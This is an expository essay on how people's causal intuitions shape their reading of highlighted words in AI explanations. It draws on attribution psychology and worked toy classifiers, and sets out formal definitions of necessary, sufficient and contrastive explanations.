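# How people's ideas about causes shape what they read into highlighted words in AI explanations

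## What a highlight shows

A highlight explanation marks the words of an input that mattered to an AI model's output. The format is common in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. Part of its appeal is that readers need no mathematics to look at it. A highlight shows which words mattered, but not how. Readers fill in the how themselves, using the same habits they use to explain events and other people's behaviour.

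Take a one-sentence film review, with two words marked:

> The sound is weak, **but** the cast is **wonderful**.

A sentiment classifier, which is a model that sorts texts by the opinion they express, has labelled this review positive. A reader could take the two marks to support any of these claims:

- Without either one of these words, the label would have been negative.
- The two words would have been enough for a positive label on their own.
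- The words explain why the label is positive rather than negative, though perhaps not why it is positive rather than mixed.
- The model treated "but" as a turn in the argument and discounted the complaint before it.
- The model first boiled the review down to these two words and then judged what was left.
- The model judged the whole review, and the marks are evidence for a decision it had already reached.
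- The reviewer liked the film because of its cast.

Some interpretations of a highlight can be true together, but others exclude each other. For example, the model can't have both picked the words before deciding and decided first. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) listed such interpretations and sorted the likelier ones into two broad readings, both of which fit the same two coloured words. In one, the highlight is a summary made before the decision, and in the other, it is evidence offered for the decision.

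### Scores, colours and marks

Language models process text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. A feature attribution method scores each part of an input for its influence on the output, so a text of n tokens gets n scores. A heat map, also called a saliency map, shows higher scores in stronger colour. A highlight shows only a yes (1) or a no (0) for each token. If each word of the film review counts as one token, its highlight is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1).

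A designer can turn a heat map into a highlight by choosing a cut-off, but this can discard a lot of information. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce graded masks over DNA sequences. A separate, fixed classifier then had to identify the genus of each masked sequence. Its accuracy, averaged over genera, was 69.88% with the graded masks, close to the 71.67% it reached on unmasked sequences. Rounding every mask value to 0 or 1 cut accuracy to 40.86%. The study used DNA rather than prose, and part of the drop may have occurred because training used only graded masks. Still, rounding clearly removed some of the information in the graded masks.

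### Two ways of producing highlights

The more common way is to score the words after a finished model has made its decision. Deletion methods erase a word, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) set out this approach for words, phrases and the model's internal units. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word inside the model. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Applied to text, the method adds the words one at a time, measures how much the output changes when word i joins the set S of words already present, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and averages that change over every order in which the words could be added. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of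 words, which means 512 subsets for the nine-word review and over a trillion for a forty-word text, so programs usually work from a sample.

The other way is to build the selection into the model. In a select-predict model, one part picks words and a second part decides from those words alone. The output is m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x), where the selector m_s returns a zero or one for each word in the text x, ⊙ blanks out every word that has a zero, and the predictor m_p receives only what remains. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained such a model on beer reviews without telling it which words to pick. Training penalised it for a wrong rating, for each word it selected, and for each break between selected and unselected words, which pushed it towards a few short phrases. In one review with five stars for appearance, they wanted such a model to select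 "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". When the model rated appearance, it passed on about 14% of the words, and 96% of those were in sentences that human annotators had assigned to appearance. The design is attractive because it guarantees that an unselected word never reaches the predictor. However, the selector processes the whole text, so its choices can depend on words it leaves out.

Scores computed after the decision have no such guarantee, and they depend on choices that a heat map does not show. Suppose a classifier gives each word a fixed weight, adds up the weights and labels a text "positive" when the total is above zero. If "wonderful" has a weight of +2, "but" +1, "weak" −1.5 and every other word 0, the film review totals 1.5. Deleting "wonderful" lowers the total by 2, and the word's gradient and Shapley value are both 2. The three methods agree because each word affects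 the total independently of the others.

In real language models, words interact. The effect of "wonderful" depends on whether "not" comes before it, and such interactions lead different methods to give different scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these scores, traces many of the disagreements to unstated choices, especially what replaces a "missing" word. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. One of the survey's worked examples shows how a score can miss an influential feature. Let the output be f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), where x runs from 0 (feature absent) to 1 (feature present). Moving from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, nearly its whole possible range. But the curve has flattened by x = 1, where its slope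 is only 0.034, so a simple gradient method would rank the feature as close to irrelevant.

### Accurate, convincing and still misread

Researchers judge explanations by two properties that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did to reach its output, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for distinguishing the two, and most later work on highlights does so.

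A highlight can be both accurate and convincing and still leave its reader with a false belief. Suppose the highlight marks the two words that added most to the invented classifier's positive total, "wonderful" and "but". It is accurate by that rule, and it is convincing because a person who read the review would also notice the turn at "but". Yet a reader who concludes that the model discounted the complaint before "but" is wrong, because the classifier ignores word order. It produces the same total and the same two marks for "The cast is wonderful, but the sound is weak", where the complaint comes last.

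Other claims from the list fare differently on the same highlight:

| What the reader concludes | What the classifier does |
|---|---|
| The label needed both words | Without "but" the total is 0.5, which is still positive |
| The two words alone would have been enough | Alone they total 3, which is positive |
| The model used nothing else | "Weak" took 1.5 off the total, more than "but" added |

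The last row depends on how the designer chose which words to highlight. If the designer had ranked words by the size of their effect in either direction, the display would have highlighted "wonderful" and "weak", with no change in the model. A reader who does not know the ranking rule cannot tell which of the two displays they are seeing.

A person's causal reading of a highlight is what they take it to mean about what made the model decide. The usual measures of faithfulness compare highlights with the model, and measures of plausibility compare them with what people find convincing, so neither checks the causal reading. In a footnote to *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) note that even when saliency scores are entirely faithful, people may understand them to mean something different. They suggest that readers fill the gaps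 in an explanation with their own sense of how a reasonable mind would proceed.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) found a similar pattern when they interviewed nine people about charts explaining an AI model's decisions on applications for a higher credit limit. The participants mostly read the charts correctly. When asked about something the charts left out, they often inferred an answer from assumptions about how the charts worked, without noticing that they had done so. This is weak evidence about highlights, because the study was small and did not involve text. But a highlight gives readers less guidance than a chart of scores, which at least has labelled axes.

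### Causes of the output and causes in the world

The final claim in the opening list, that the reviewer liked the film because of its cast, may well be true. The highlight has almost no bearing on it, because what caused the model's output is a separate question from what caused the outcome in the world. Here, the word "wonderful" helped to produce the label "positive", but the reviewer wrote it because they already liked the film. Deleting the word could change the label without changing the reviewer's opinion.

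Predictive models use such traces whenever they help predict the outcome. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that a model may rely on causes of the outcome, on its effects, and on stand-ins for unrecorded influences. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, use the example of a system that predicts salaries. Renting a penthouse is a fair sign of a high salary, but it would not lead to a raise.

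This mistake is easier to make when the true causes are less obvious. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) discusses an algorithm that assesses people's risk of long-term unemployment, with an explanation that shows the feature "56+" pushing the assessment towards high risk. The explanation describes the algorithm, but a caseworker can easily misread it as a finding about the labour market, that being over 55 causes people to stay unemployed. The paper attributes this to the form of such explanations, since people also use "because X, therefore Y" to state causes in the world.

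People who look at highlighted words also merge the two questions. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 participants to compare highlighted words with written explanations from a system that detects fake product reviews. In their comments, participants tended to treat why the classifier had called a review fake and why the review was fake as one question. The researchers think it is reasonable to want both answers and propose that a good explanation should give them. Perhaps it should, but a highlight is poorly suited to giving both. It can help with the second question only if the model relies on signs that really do separate fake reviews from honest ones, and the highlighting doesn't show whether it does. The researchers stress that fake and genuine reviews often share the same vocabulary.

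A deletion score supports a causal claim about the model's output. Somebody removed a word, ran the model again and saw the output change, which is a small experiment on the model. The result is narrow, since it holds for that word in that text with that replacement, and most of the claims in the opening list go well beyond it. Sarpong and Commey list "Feature i caused the prediction" among statements that applied papers make and that no standard attribution method supports without strong further assumptions, which seems too strict for a deletion score.

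### Highlights for current language models

A sentiment classifier returns one label, so one list of scores explains it. The language models in chat assistants write their answers token by token, and each new token can depend on different parts of the prompt. The scores therefore form a grid, with one list for each token of the answer. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes an interface that shows this grid as an interactive heat map. The interface also passes the heat map to a second AI model, which describes it in ordinary language. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) puts token scores to practical use, finding which parts of a long prompt affect the output when a language model designs algorithms.

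New scoring methods for these models keep appearing. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of gradient methods and tests them on six large language models by removing tokens and observing how the predictions change. Two of the variants beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik and Bastian, 2026) combines three quantities: the influence that passes from token to token through the model's layers, the output's slope and curvature, and the information lost when a token is hidden. Adding curvature is one way to address the problems of flattened slopes and interacting words.

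It is still unclear what better scores for highlights are useful for. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (University of Copenhagen, 2026), tested whether highlights can show how a model used the documents supplied with a question. Highlights that scored well on faithfulness did not necessarily show this well. Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models largely an open problem, partly because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and partly because nobody has settled whether to mark tokens, phrases or whole documents.

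## How people explain events and behaviour

Even if the scores were more accurate, readers would still have to decide what the highlights mean. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied how people infer causes from a few observations, and researchers on AI explanations have borrowed heavily from their work. Nearly all of that work concerns people, objects and everyday events, so its implications for highlighted words are hypotheses, and some findings carry over more easily than others.

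### Stories about moving shapes

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened and shut. They asked a first group of 34 women to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". The others described the shapes as living beings, nearly always people, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a woman, who arrives with another man. The men fight, the couple escapes, and the first man smashes up the room in a rage.

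Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 women to treat the shapes as people, and asked about their characters and motives. Their answers were very similar. All but one called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 said that the disc went into the "house" out of fear or for protection. *"Apparent Behavior" Revisited* (1973) supported these findings using rating scales instead of free descriptions.

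Malle and Ickes (2000) report in *Fritz Heider* that Heider recalled planning the small triangle and the disc as lovers or friends and the large triangle as a bully. The viewers had largely understood a story that somebody put there, which complicates the film's frequent use as proof that people project minds onto anything that moves. A third group, of 44, watched the film backwards, a sequence nobody had scripted. The questions they were asked again treated the shapes as people, and all but two of the women described human actions, but this time the stories diverged. One viewer saw a prisoner and his executioner, and another saw a couple arguing over their child.

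A highlight is more like the reversed film, because a scoring program doesn't mark words to tell a story. If the comparison holds, readers will see a purpose behind the marks, and each will explain them coherently, but their explanations will conflict.

In one scene of the reversed film, the large triangle moves in front and the two smaller shapes follow. Four viewers described the small shapes as chasing the large one, while five described the large one as leading them. The viewers who saw a chase had taken the large triangle for a coward or a wrongdoer, and those who saw it leading had mostly taken it for a bully or a person of initiative. A highlight is ambiguous in a similar way, since the marked words may have led to the decision or the decision to the marked words. Readers may decide which by what they already believe about the model. They will have less to go on than the viewers did,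 because a highlight does not move, and much of the agreement about the original film came from motion, such as which shape moved first and which one struck the other.

### Reasons and other causes

Heider's theory of attribution began with the perception of objects. Someone looking at a house will say "I see a house", not "I see sunlight", although only light reaches the eye. Heider used the word "attribution" for this step from sensations to the object behind them, and later applied the idea to people, whose motives, abilities and feelings observers infer from behaviour. A reader who looks at highlighted words in this way will soon see a model that "goes by praise" instead of coloured words.

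According to Malle and Ickes, later psychologists misread Heider's 1958 book. They took its central distinction to be between causes in the person and causes in the situation, but Heider cared more about whether behaviour was intentional. Sadness at the thought of a dead brother, for example, comes from within a person but is not intentional. Heider also distinguished explaining why somebody succeeded from explaining why they acted at all, which requires identifying a motive.

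Malle's theory develops the second question. Knobe and Malle discuss a woman named Jessie who punishes her son. "He broke the window" gives her reason, because she could have had that thought in mind when she decided. "She is a tyrant" may also be true and may help explain the punishment, but Jessie did not think, "I am a tyrant, therefore I should punish my son." Her character is part of the causal history of her reason. Other causes affect the outcome without affecting the person's mind at all. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022), which adapts Malle's categories to AI, gives the example of a bank robbery that succeeds because the alarm is faulty. Other psychologists use different categories. *How people explain their own and others' behavior* (2015) proposes seven, including goals, dispositions and temporary states such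 as emotions.

The word "wonderful" in the film review is a reason if the model took the praise as grounds for a positive label, and merely a cause if its presence raised a number. The invented classifier of the previous section only adds up numbers. But a human judge would offer "wonderful" as a reason, so on Malle's theory readers should be quick to take it as one. Nobody thinks "there is a comma, therefore the film is good", so a reader who saw a marked comma would have to look for another sort of cause, such as a fault or a quirk of the training data. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how easily people can attribute beliefs to a model. A user who sees a translation system always give "doctor" a masculine form may conclude that the system believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit beliefs.

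People also distinguish between explaining one event and judging someone's character. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, imagines that Paul has helped Linda today. Almost everyone who knows Linda helps her, and Paul helps almost everyone he knows, but he has hardly ever helped Linda before. In experiments with this pattern of information, people mostly attribute the event to the particular occasion. Hilton adds that they would probably still call Paul a helpful person. Similarly, someone who has seen "wonderful" highlighted in twenty positive reviews has some grounds for thinking that the model generally relies on the word, but still doesn't know whether it made the difference in the twenty-first.

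### Why this rather than that

When people ask why something happened, they mostly have an alternative in mind that they don't state. Lipton (1990) called the event that needs explaining the fact, and the alternative the foil. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the terms with the sentence "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty." Thirst is a good explanation if the foil is drinking nothing, but not if the foil is drinking tea, which would also have quenched his thirst. "Because he hates tea" explains why he didn't drink tea, but not why he drank anything.

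Hilton makes the same point by asking why the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Japan. If the foil is defeating Japan by conventional means, the usual justification is the lives that would have been lost in an island-by-island campaign. If the foil is bombing North Korea in 1951, the answer might be that in 1945 the United States did not fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies. The bombing would not have happened without the war, but the war doesn't explain why the United States used the bomb rather than conventional means, because the two countries would have been at war either way.

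A highlight doesn't specify a foil, the alternative outcome with which a reader compares the actual one. When a classifier has only two labels, readers can hardly choose the wrong foil because there is only one alternative. When it predicts a star rating, one reader may wonder why it gave four stars rather than five and another why it gave four rather than one, and the same highlights can't be equally good answers to both questions. A chat assistant's model chooses each token from many thousands, so there are many more possible foils. Two readers could therefore disagree about a highlight without noticing that they have asked different questions. Some readers may also supply no foil and only want to know which words counted.

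### Picking one cause out of many

Every event has too many necessary conditions to list. Hilton borrows an example from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, in which a train crashes but would have stayed on the track if it had been slower, if it had carried less, or if a rail had not been bent. Trains regularly run at that speed with that load, so people name the bent rail as the cause. Hesslow addressed how people choose among these conditions in *The problem of causal selection* (1988). Hilton builds on Hesslow's proposal that people compare the event with a case in which it did not happen and name whatever differs. If they compare the crash with a normal day on the railway, they name the abnormal condition, which here is the bent rail.

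Later experiments found that this preference for abnormal causes can reverse when either cause alone would have been enough. In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg showed some participants clips of two billiard balls heading for a third. Each ball had to pass a barrier, one of which let balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. Both balls got through, and the third ball rolled through a gate. Other participants saw two office workers, one of whom had come in against the boss's instructions, set off a motion detector. Participants then chose which ball or worker better explained the outcome. Of the 154 participants whose answers counted, 89% chose the abnormal cause when the outcome needed both causes, but only 32% did when either would have been enough.

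Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, in *Normality and actual causal strength* (2017), had predicted a weaker role for abnormal causes in the second situation. In their model, people judge a cause by imagining other ways things could have gone, and normal possibilities come to mind more often. Other psychologists think that people pick out whoever deserves blame, or whatever would be best to change next time. For highlighted words, the effect should vanish if it depends on blame, since nobody blames a word, but survive if it depends on finding something to change, since words are easy to change. The results for billiard balls favour the second possibility, because the balls deserve no blame and the pattern was much the same as for the office workers.

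If the preference does extend to text, readers will expect highlights on words that stand out, and an accurate highlight on a very ordinary word will seem like a mistake to them. This assumes that they take the highlighted words to be "the" causes. Woodward argues in *What Explains Causal Selection?* that selecting a cause is only one of many kinds of causal judgement. A person who blames the bent rail can agree that the train's speed was also a cause, and a reader could similarly treat the highlighted words as a few contributors among others.

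### Explanation as conversation

Hilton argues more broadly that explaining is a form of conversation and follows the rules of conversation. He takes these rules from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people who talk cooperatively try to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. Listeners expect this, so when a speaker names one cause, they assume that it is relevant to their question and that it is all they need for now.

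Hilton showed that an explanation can become less relevant to people without seeming less likely to be true. In one example, a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. Some participants then learned that the blow was part of a routine factory test. They remained about as sure that the hammer had broken the watch, but found this explanation less informative and less relevant. Since most watches pass the test, a fault in the glass now seems the better explanation. In another example, a factory worker blames his lung cancer on his workplace. When participants learned that he smoked heavily and that the disease ran in his family, they did become less sure that the factory was the cause.

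A person explaining something can adapt the explanation to the listener. Hilton notes that "the faulty seals" and "the cold weather" were both true explanations of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, and that the better one depends on whether someone is asking about the shuttle's design or the decision to launch. A scoring program doesn't adapt in this way, but its readers may assume that it does. They would then think that the marked words answer whatever question they had in mind and that the unmarked words didn't matter. The second assumption can be false, as the unmarked "weak" in the film review showed.

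Readers of a highlighted text can already see every word, so the highlights can only add information about causes. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard discuss a similar case in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*. Bob knows that a house had a thatched roof and that there had been no rain, but he doesn't know what makes houses burn. When somebody tells him that the house caught fire because the roof was thatched, he learns that thatch is a fire risk, but nothing new about the house.

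Their model separates two ways of taking in such an answer. A literal listener only rules out the situations w in which the message m would be false:

P(w | m) ∝ P(w) × [1 if m is true in w, otherwise 0]

A pragmatic listener also considers how likely a helpful speaker would have been to choose that message:

P(w | m) ∝ P(w) × P(speaker says m | w)

Kirfel and colleagues' second experiment, with 143 participants, shows how far the pragmatic step can take people. Participants learned that a man called Ben had watched the whole scene and had named one of the two causes. They then had to work out whether the outcome had needed both. When choosing for themselves, they had picked the abnormal cause 87% of the time if both were needed and 33% of the time if either was enough. Suppose Ben has the same habits and the two situations start out equally likely. If he names the abnormal cause, the probability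 that both were needed is

(0.87 × 0.5) / (0.87 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) = 0.725.

Participants answered on a scale from 0 (either cause was enough) to 100 (both were needed). Those who heard Ben name the abnormal cause averaged 74, and those who heard him name the normal one averaged 27. A literal listener would have stayed at 50, because both causes contributed in either situation.

The same inference can go wrong with a highlight. Suppose two words contribute to a label, one common in reviews and one rare, and a program marks whichever has the higher Shapley value. If the label needs both words, the second one added contributes everything, and if either word is enough, the first one does. Averaged over both orders, each word gets one half in both cases, so the program has to break the tie arbitrarily. If it marks the rare word, the mark carries no information about whether the label needed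 both, yet a reader with the participants' habits would become about 72% confident that it did.

The participants' inference was understandable, because they knew that Ben had seen everything and had chosen what to mention. People who come across marked text usually have to guess whether the marker read everything and chose what to mark. Marzouk's 2018 catalogue of reasons for marking text, which Jacovi and colleagues summarise, shows that people mark things such as passages that are easy to forget, definitions, unclear points to look into later, summaries, and statements that contradict their own beliefs. The same yellow stripe can mean "this is the main point" or "this can't be right", and the reader of a used textbook has to work out which. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that people understand marked text according to how they think the marks came about. When a program highlights words,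 the reader has to guess why it marked them.

### The route into AI research

Many of these ideas reached AI researchers through Miller's 2019 survey of how the social sciences understand explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg, who credit the survey as a particular inspiration, draw on it to distinguish causal attribution, which assigns a chain of causes to a decision, from social attribution, which is the purpose or intent people see behind that chain. They argue that research on highlights had considered only causal attribution, and they propose aligned faithfulness, which requires an explanation to fit the social attribution as well. Miller also lists several purposes of explanation, including learning, teaching, assigning blame and persuading. Jacovi and Goldberg use this list to argue against making highlights as convincing as possible, since someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand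 the decision, not to be persuaded to accept it.

Jacovi and Goldberg cite the film of moving shapes and write that "clearly, the same phenomenon persists" when people try to understand a model's predictions, but they do not test this. It may well be true, though it is less clear for some of the findings than for others. A reader needs only a question in mind to have a foil. To draw conclusions from the choice of marks, as Kirfel and colleagues' participants did from Ben's choice, the reader must also think that somebody or something chose the marks helpfully. To see the marked words as reasons, the reader must think the model can have reasons. Someone who thinks of the model as a calculator might have a foil without drawing conclusions from the choice of marks or seeing the marked words as reasons.

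Jacovi and colleagues cite more direct evidence on this last point, from a 2021 study by Ehsan and colleagues. Both students of AI and people without that training attributed human-like mental abilities to AI systems based on their explanations. They did so more when an explanation was in ordinary language and less when it contained no explicit justification. A highlight contains no explicit justification and adds no sentences, so it should give a weaker impression of a mind than a written explanation would.

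## Highlighted words as causes, contrasts and sufficient reasons

Two readers can disagree about a highlight even if neither thinks the model has a mind. Both may think the highlighted words caused the output, but one may mean that the words were necessary, so the output would have been different without them, while the other may mean that they were sufficient to produce it on their own.

In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) find the same ambiguity in the word "important". In their example, "I hate women", the word "women" should be fairly necessary for a good detector to label the sentence hate speech, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. But it should not be sufficient, because merely mentioning women is not hateful.

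### A message of three words

A small invented classifier makes the difference easy to check. It sorts customers' messages into Billing, Delivery or Praise by adding up points, and the highest score decides the label. "Refund" and "charged" each add 2 to Billing, "late" adds 3 to Delivery, and Praise starts at 1. This is what happens to the message "refund charged late" under every possible deletion:

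| Words left | Billing | Delivery | Praise | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund charged late | 4 | 3 | 1 | Billing |
| refund charged | 4 | 0 | 1 | Billing |
| refund late | 2 | 3 | 1 | Delivery |
| charged late | 2 | 3 | 1 | Delivery |
| refund | 2 | 0 | 1 | Billing |
| charged | 2 | 0 | 1 | Billing |
| late | 0 | 3 | 1 | Delivery |
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | Praise |

In the full message, both Billing words are needed for the Billing label, because deleting either one changes the label to Delivery. Yet either word shown alone is labelled Billing. The results differ because deleting "refund" leaves "late" in place, with its 3 points for Delivery, while showing "refund" alone removes "late" as well.

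Suppose the customer had written only "refund charged". Deleting either word leaves a Billing score of 2, which is still higher than the Praise score. Each word is still sufficient alone, but neither is necessary any more.

The two words each contribute 2 points to the Billing score in both messages, so a heat map of that score colours them equally in both. It leaves "late" uncoloured where it occurs. A reader who concludes from the colours that "without 'refund', this message would have gone to another department" is right about the longer message but wrong about the shorter one.

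A designer could try to fix this by scoring the label instead of the Billing points. If the output counts as 1 for Billing and 0 for anything else, the Shapley values in the longer message are 0.67 for each Billing word and −0.33 for "late". In the shorter message, they are 0.5 for each Billing word. The values differ, but few readers could tell from them that removing either Billing word would change the label in the longer message but not in the shorter one.

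One weaker causal claim is true of both messages. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Tan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a but-for cause, whose removal alone changes the output, from an "actual cause" as the computer scientist Joseph Halpern defines it. Roughly, an actual cause only has to change the output under some setting of the other features. In "refund charged", the word "refund" is not a but-for cause, but it is an actual cause because it would decide between Billing and Praise if "charged" were absent. "Late" is never an actual cause of Billing. A reader who concludes only that the coloured words played some part in the decision is therefore right about both messages, but any stronger conclusion may be wrong.

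### Exact definitions

Let f(x) be the label that the model gives to the text x, S the set of marked words and R the rest. The notation (x_S; z_R) stands for a text that keeps the marked words and has z in place of the rest, and b stands for blanks. The stronger readings then become conditions that somebody can test:

| Reading of the marked words S | Condition | "Refund" in "refund charged late" | "Refund" in "refund charged" |
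|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | f(b_S; x_R) ≠ f(x) | Yes | No |
| Sufficient when all else is hidden | f(x_S; b_R) = f(x) | Yes | Yes |
| Sufficient however the rest varies | f(x_S; z_R) = f(x) for every z | No | Yes |
| Contrastive, with Delivery as the foil | f(b_S; x_R) = Delivery | Yes | No |

In the third row, "every z" means every way of keeping or deleting the other words in the same message. If z could also add words, adding "late" would make "refund" fail the test in the shorter message too. In the longer message, "refund" and "charged" together pass the test, because their 4 points outscore Delivery with or without "late".

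The two versions of sufficiency come from Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*. Hiding the other words is easy, especially in language models trained with a special token for missing words. But a text full of blanks may be unlike the model's normal input, so its answer may be poor evidence of how it handles ordinary text. Letting the other words vary freely avoids dependence on one choice of blank and suits safety-critical systems, where a single counterexample matters, but the sufficient set can become very large.

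A third version requires only that the label usually survives:

P(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ δ

Here z is a text drawn at random from those that contain the marked words, and δ is a threshold such as 0.9. Suppose "charged" and "late" each stay in the longer message with probability one half, independently. With "refund" fixed, the label is Billing in three of the four equally likely cases, so the probability of Billing is 0.75. If "late" stays only 10% of the time, that probability rises to 0.95. Whether "refund" meets the 0.9 threshold can therefore depend on which messages the designer considers typical.

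Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, show that marking more words can make a sufficient set less safe when explaining single decisions under the probabilistic definition. In the example, with even odds for each unmarked word, fixing "late" as well as "refund" lowers the probability of Billing from 0.75 to 0.5.

Necessity also has stricter and looser versions when words can be replaced rather than deleted. Bassan, Huang and Katz call a set of features a contrastive reason if some change to it alters the output. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, require the output to change whenever all the features in the set change. A word like "refund" could easily pass the looser test and fail the stricter one, since replacing it with another billing word may preserve the label.

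One definition can also allow several correct answers. In an example from *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 thesis, "tastes" and "good" are enough to produce the model's output, but so are "tastes" and "refreshing". Many programs that look for a smallest sufficient set return only one. For "refund charged", such a program would mark one word, while Shapley values would give both words equal credit. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) treats the two kinds of answer as different goals, either of which can give a correct explanation of the same prediction. An unmarked word may therefore be irrelevant, or it may belong to another sufficient set that the program did not return.

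Finally, whether a word is sufficient or necessary can depend on whether the output is the label or the score behind it. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a set as sufficient if keeping it preserves the model's numerical output to within a tolerance ε, and as necessary if removing it brings the output to within ε of a baseline. For the Billing score of the longer message, with a baseline of 0 and an ε of 1, keeping only "refund" gives 2 instead of 4, and removing it leaves 2 instead of 0. The word is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the score, although it was both for the label.

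Even after a definition is chosen, the smallest sufficient set can be hard to find. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that for a common class of neural networks the problem is NP-complete when everything outside the set is hidden, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. The stricter version is even harder. Programs for large models therefore rely on approximations and may mark more words than the definition requires.

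### Rather than Delivery, or rather than Praise

Which words were necessary also depends on the foil, the alternative that a reader has in mind. For "refund charged late", somebody in the delivery department may wonder why the message did not come to them, while somebody who collects compliments may wonder why it was not Praise:

| | Why not Delivery? | Why not Praise? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing's lead over the foil | 1 | 3 |
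| What each word adds to that lead | refund 2, charged 2, late −3 | refund 2, charged 2, late 0 |
| Fewest deletions that put the foil ahead of Billing | "refund" or "charged" | "refund" and "charged" |
| Fewest deletions that make the foil the label | "refund" or "charged" | all three words |

Each Billing word was necessary when the foil was Delivery, but neither was necessary against Praise, because a single Billing word scores 2 and Praise scores only 1.

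The last two rows differ for Praise because the message has a third possible label, Delivery. Deleting both Billing words puts Praise ahead of Billing, but "late" then makes the label Delivery. The label becomes Praise only if "late" is deleted too. "Late" therefore helps explain why the message was not labeled Praise, even though it did not affect the comparison between Billing and Praise and only favored Delivery over Billing.

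Formal work on foils mostly uses the stricter test, in which the label must become the foil. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) calls the result a targeted contrastive explanation, and notes that with only two classes it is the same as an ordinary contrastive explanation. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) gives the example of a patient who is diagnosed by a classifier with type 2 of a disease and asks why it isn't type 0. The method merges all the other diagnoses into one class, "not type 0", and looks for the smallest changes to the test results that would change the diagnosis to type 0.

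For the message, this means merging Billing and Delivery into one class, "not Praise". Any one of the three words keeps the message in that class, whatever happens to the other two. So when Praise is the foil, each word is sufficient and none is necessary. Highlighting only "refund" and "charged" would leave out a word that was enough to rule out Praise.

A designer who knows the foil, the alternative label a reader has in mind, can build a highlight for it. An ordinary highlight leaves the reader to choose the foil, and a reader who concludes that the label needed "refund" would be right if the foil is Delivery but wrong if it is Praise.

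### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Nobody can list every deletion for a long text, and some models give different answers to the same input. Researchers therefore estimate how often a word is necessary or sufficient. The standard formulas come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, which Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, developed further. Let X be 1 if a possible cause is present and 0 if it is absent, and let Y be 1 if the outcome occurs. Y_x is the value the outcome would take if somebody put the cause in place, and Y_x′ the value it would take if somebody removed it. The probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS) are then:

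PN = P(Y_x′ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

PS = P(Y_x = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

The probability of necessity measures how often the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, among cases where both occurred. *Answering Causal Queries at Layer 3 with DiscoSCMs* (2023) points out that lawsuits often depend on this question. The probability of sufficiency measures how often adding the cause would have produced the outcome, among cases where neither occurred.

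If the eight messages in the first table are equally likely, we can calculate the probability that "refund" is necessary or sufficient for the label Billing. Three messages contain "refund" and have that label. Deleting the word changes the label of two of them, "refund" and "refund charged late", so its probability of necessity is 2/3. Three messages lack "refund" and have another label. Adding the word changes the label to Billing in two of them, the blank message and "charged late", so its probability of sufficiency is also 2/3. These probabilities describe the word across many messages, so they don't show whether it was necessary in a particular one. It was necessary in "refund charged late" but not in "refund charged".

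Tian and Pearl had to work out upper and lower bounds for these probabilities, because data about the world rarely show what would have happened to the same case without the cause. An AI model is easier to study because researchers can run it again on an altered input, but choosing the alteration is difficult.

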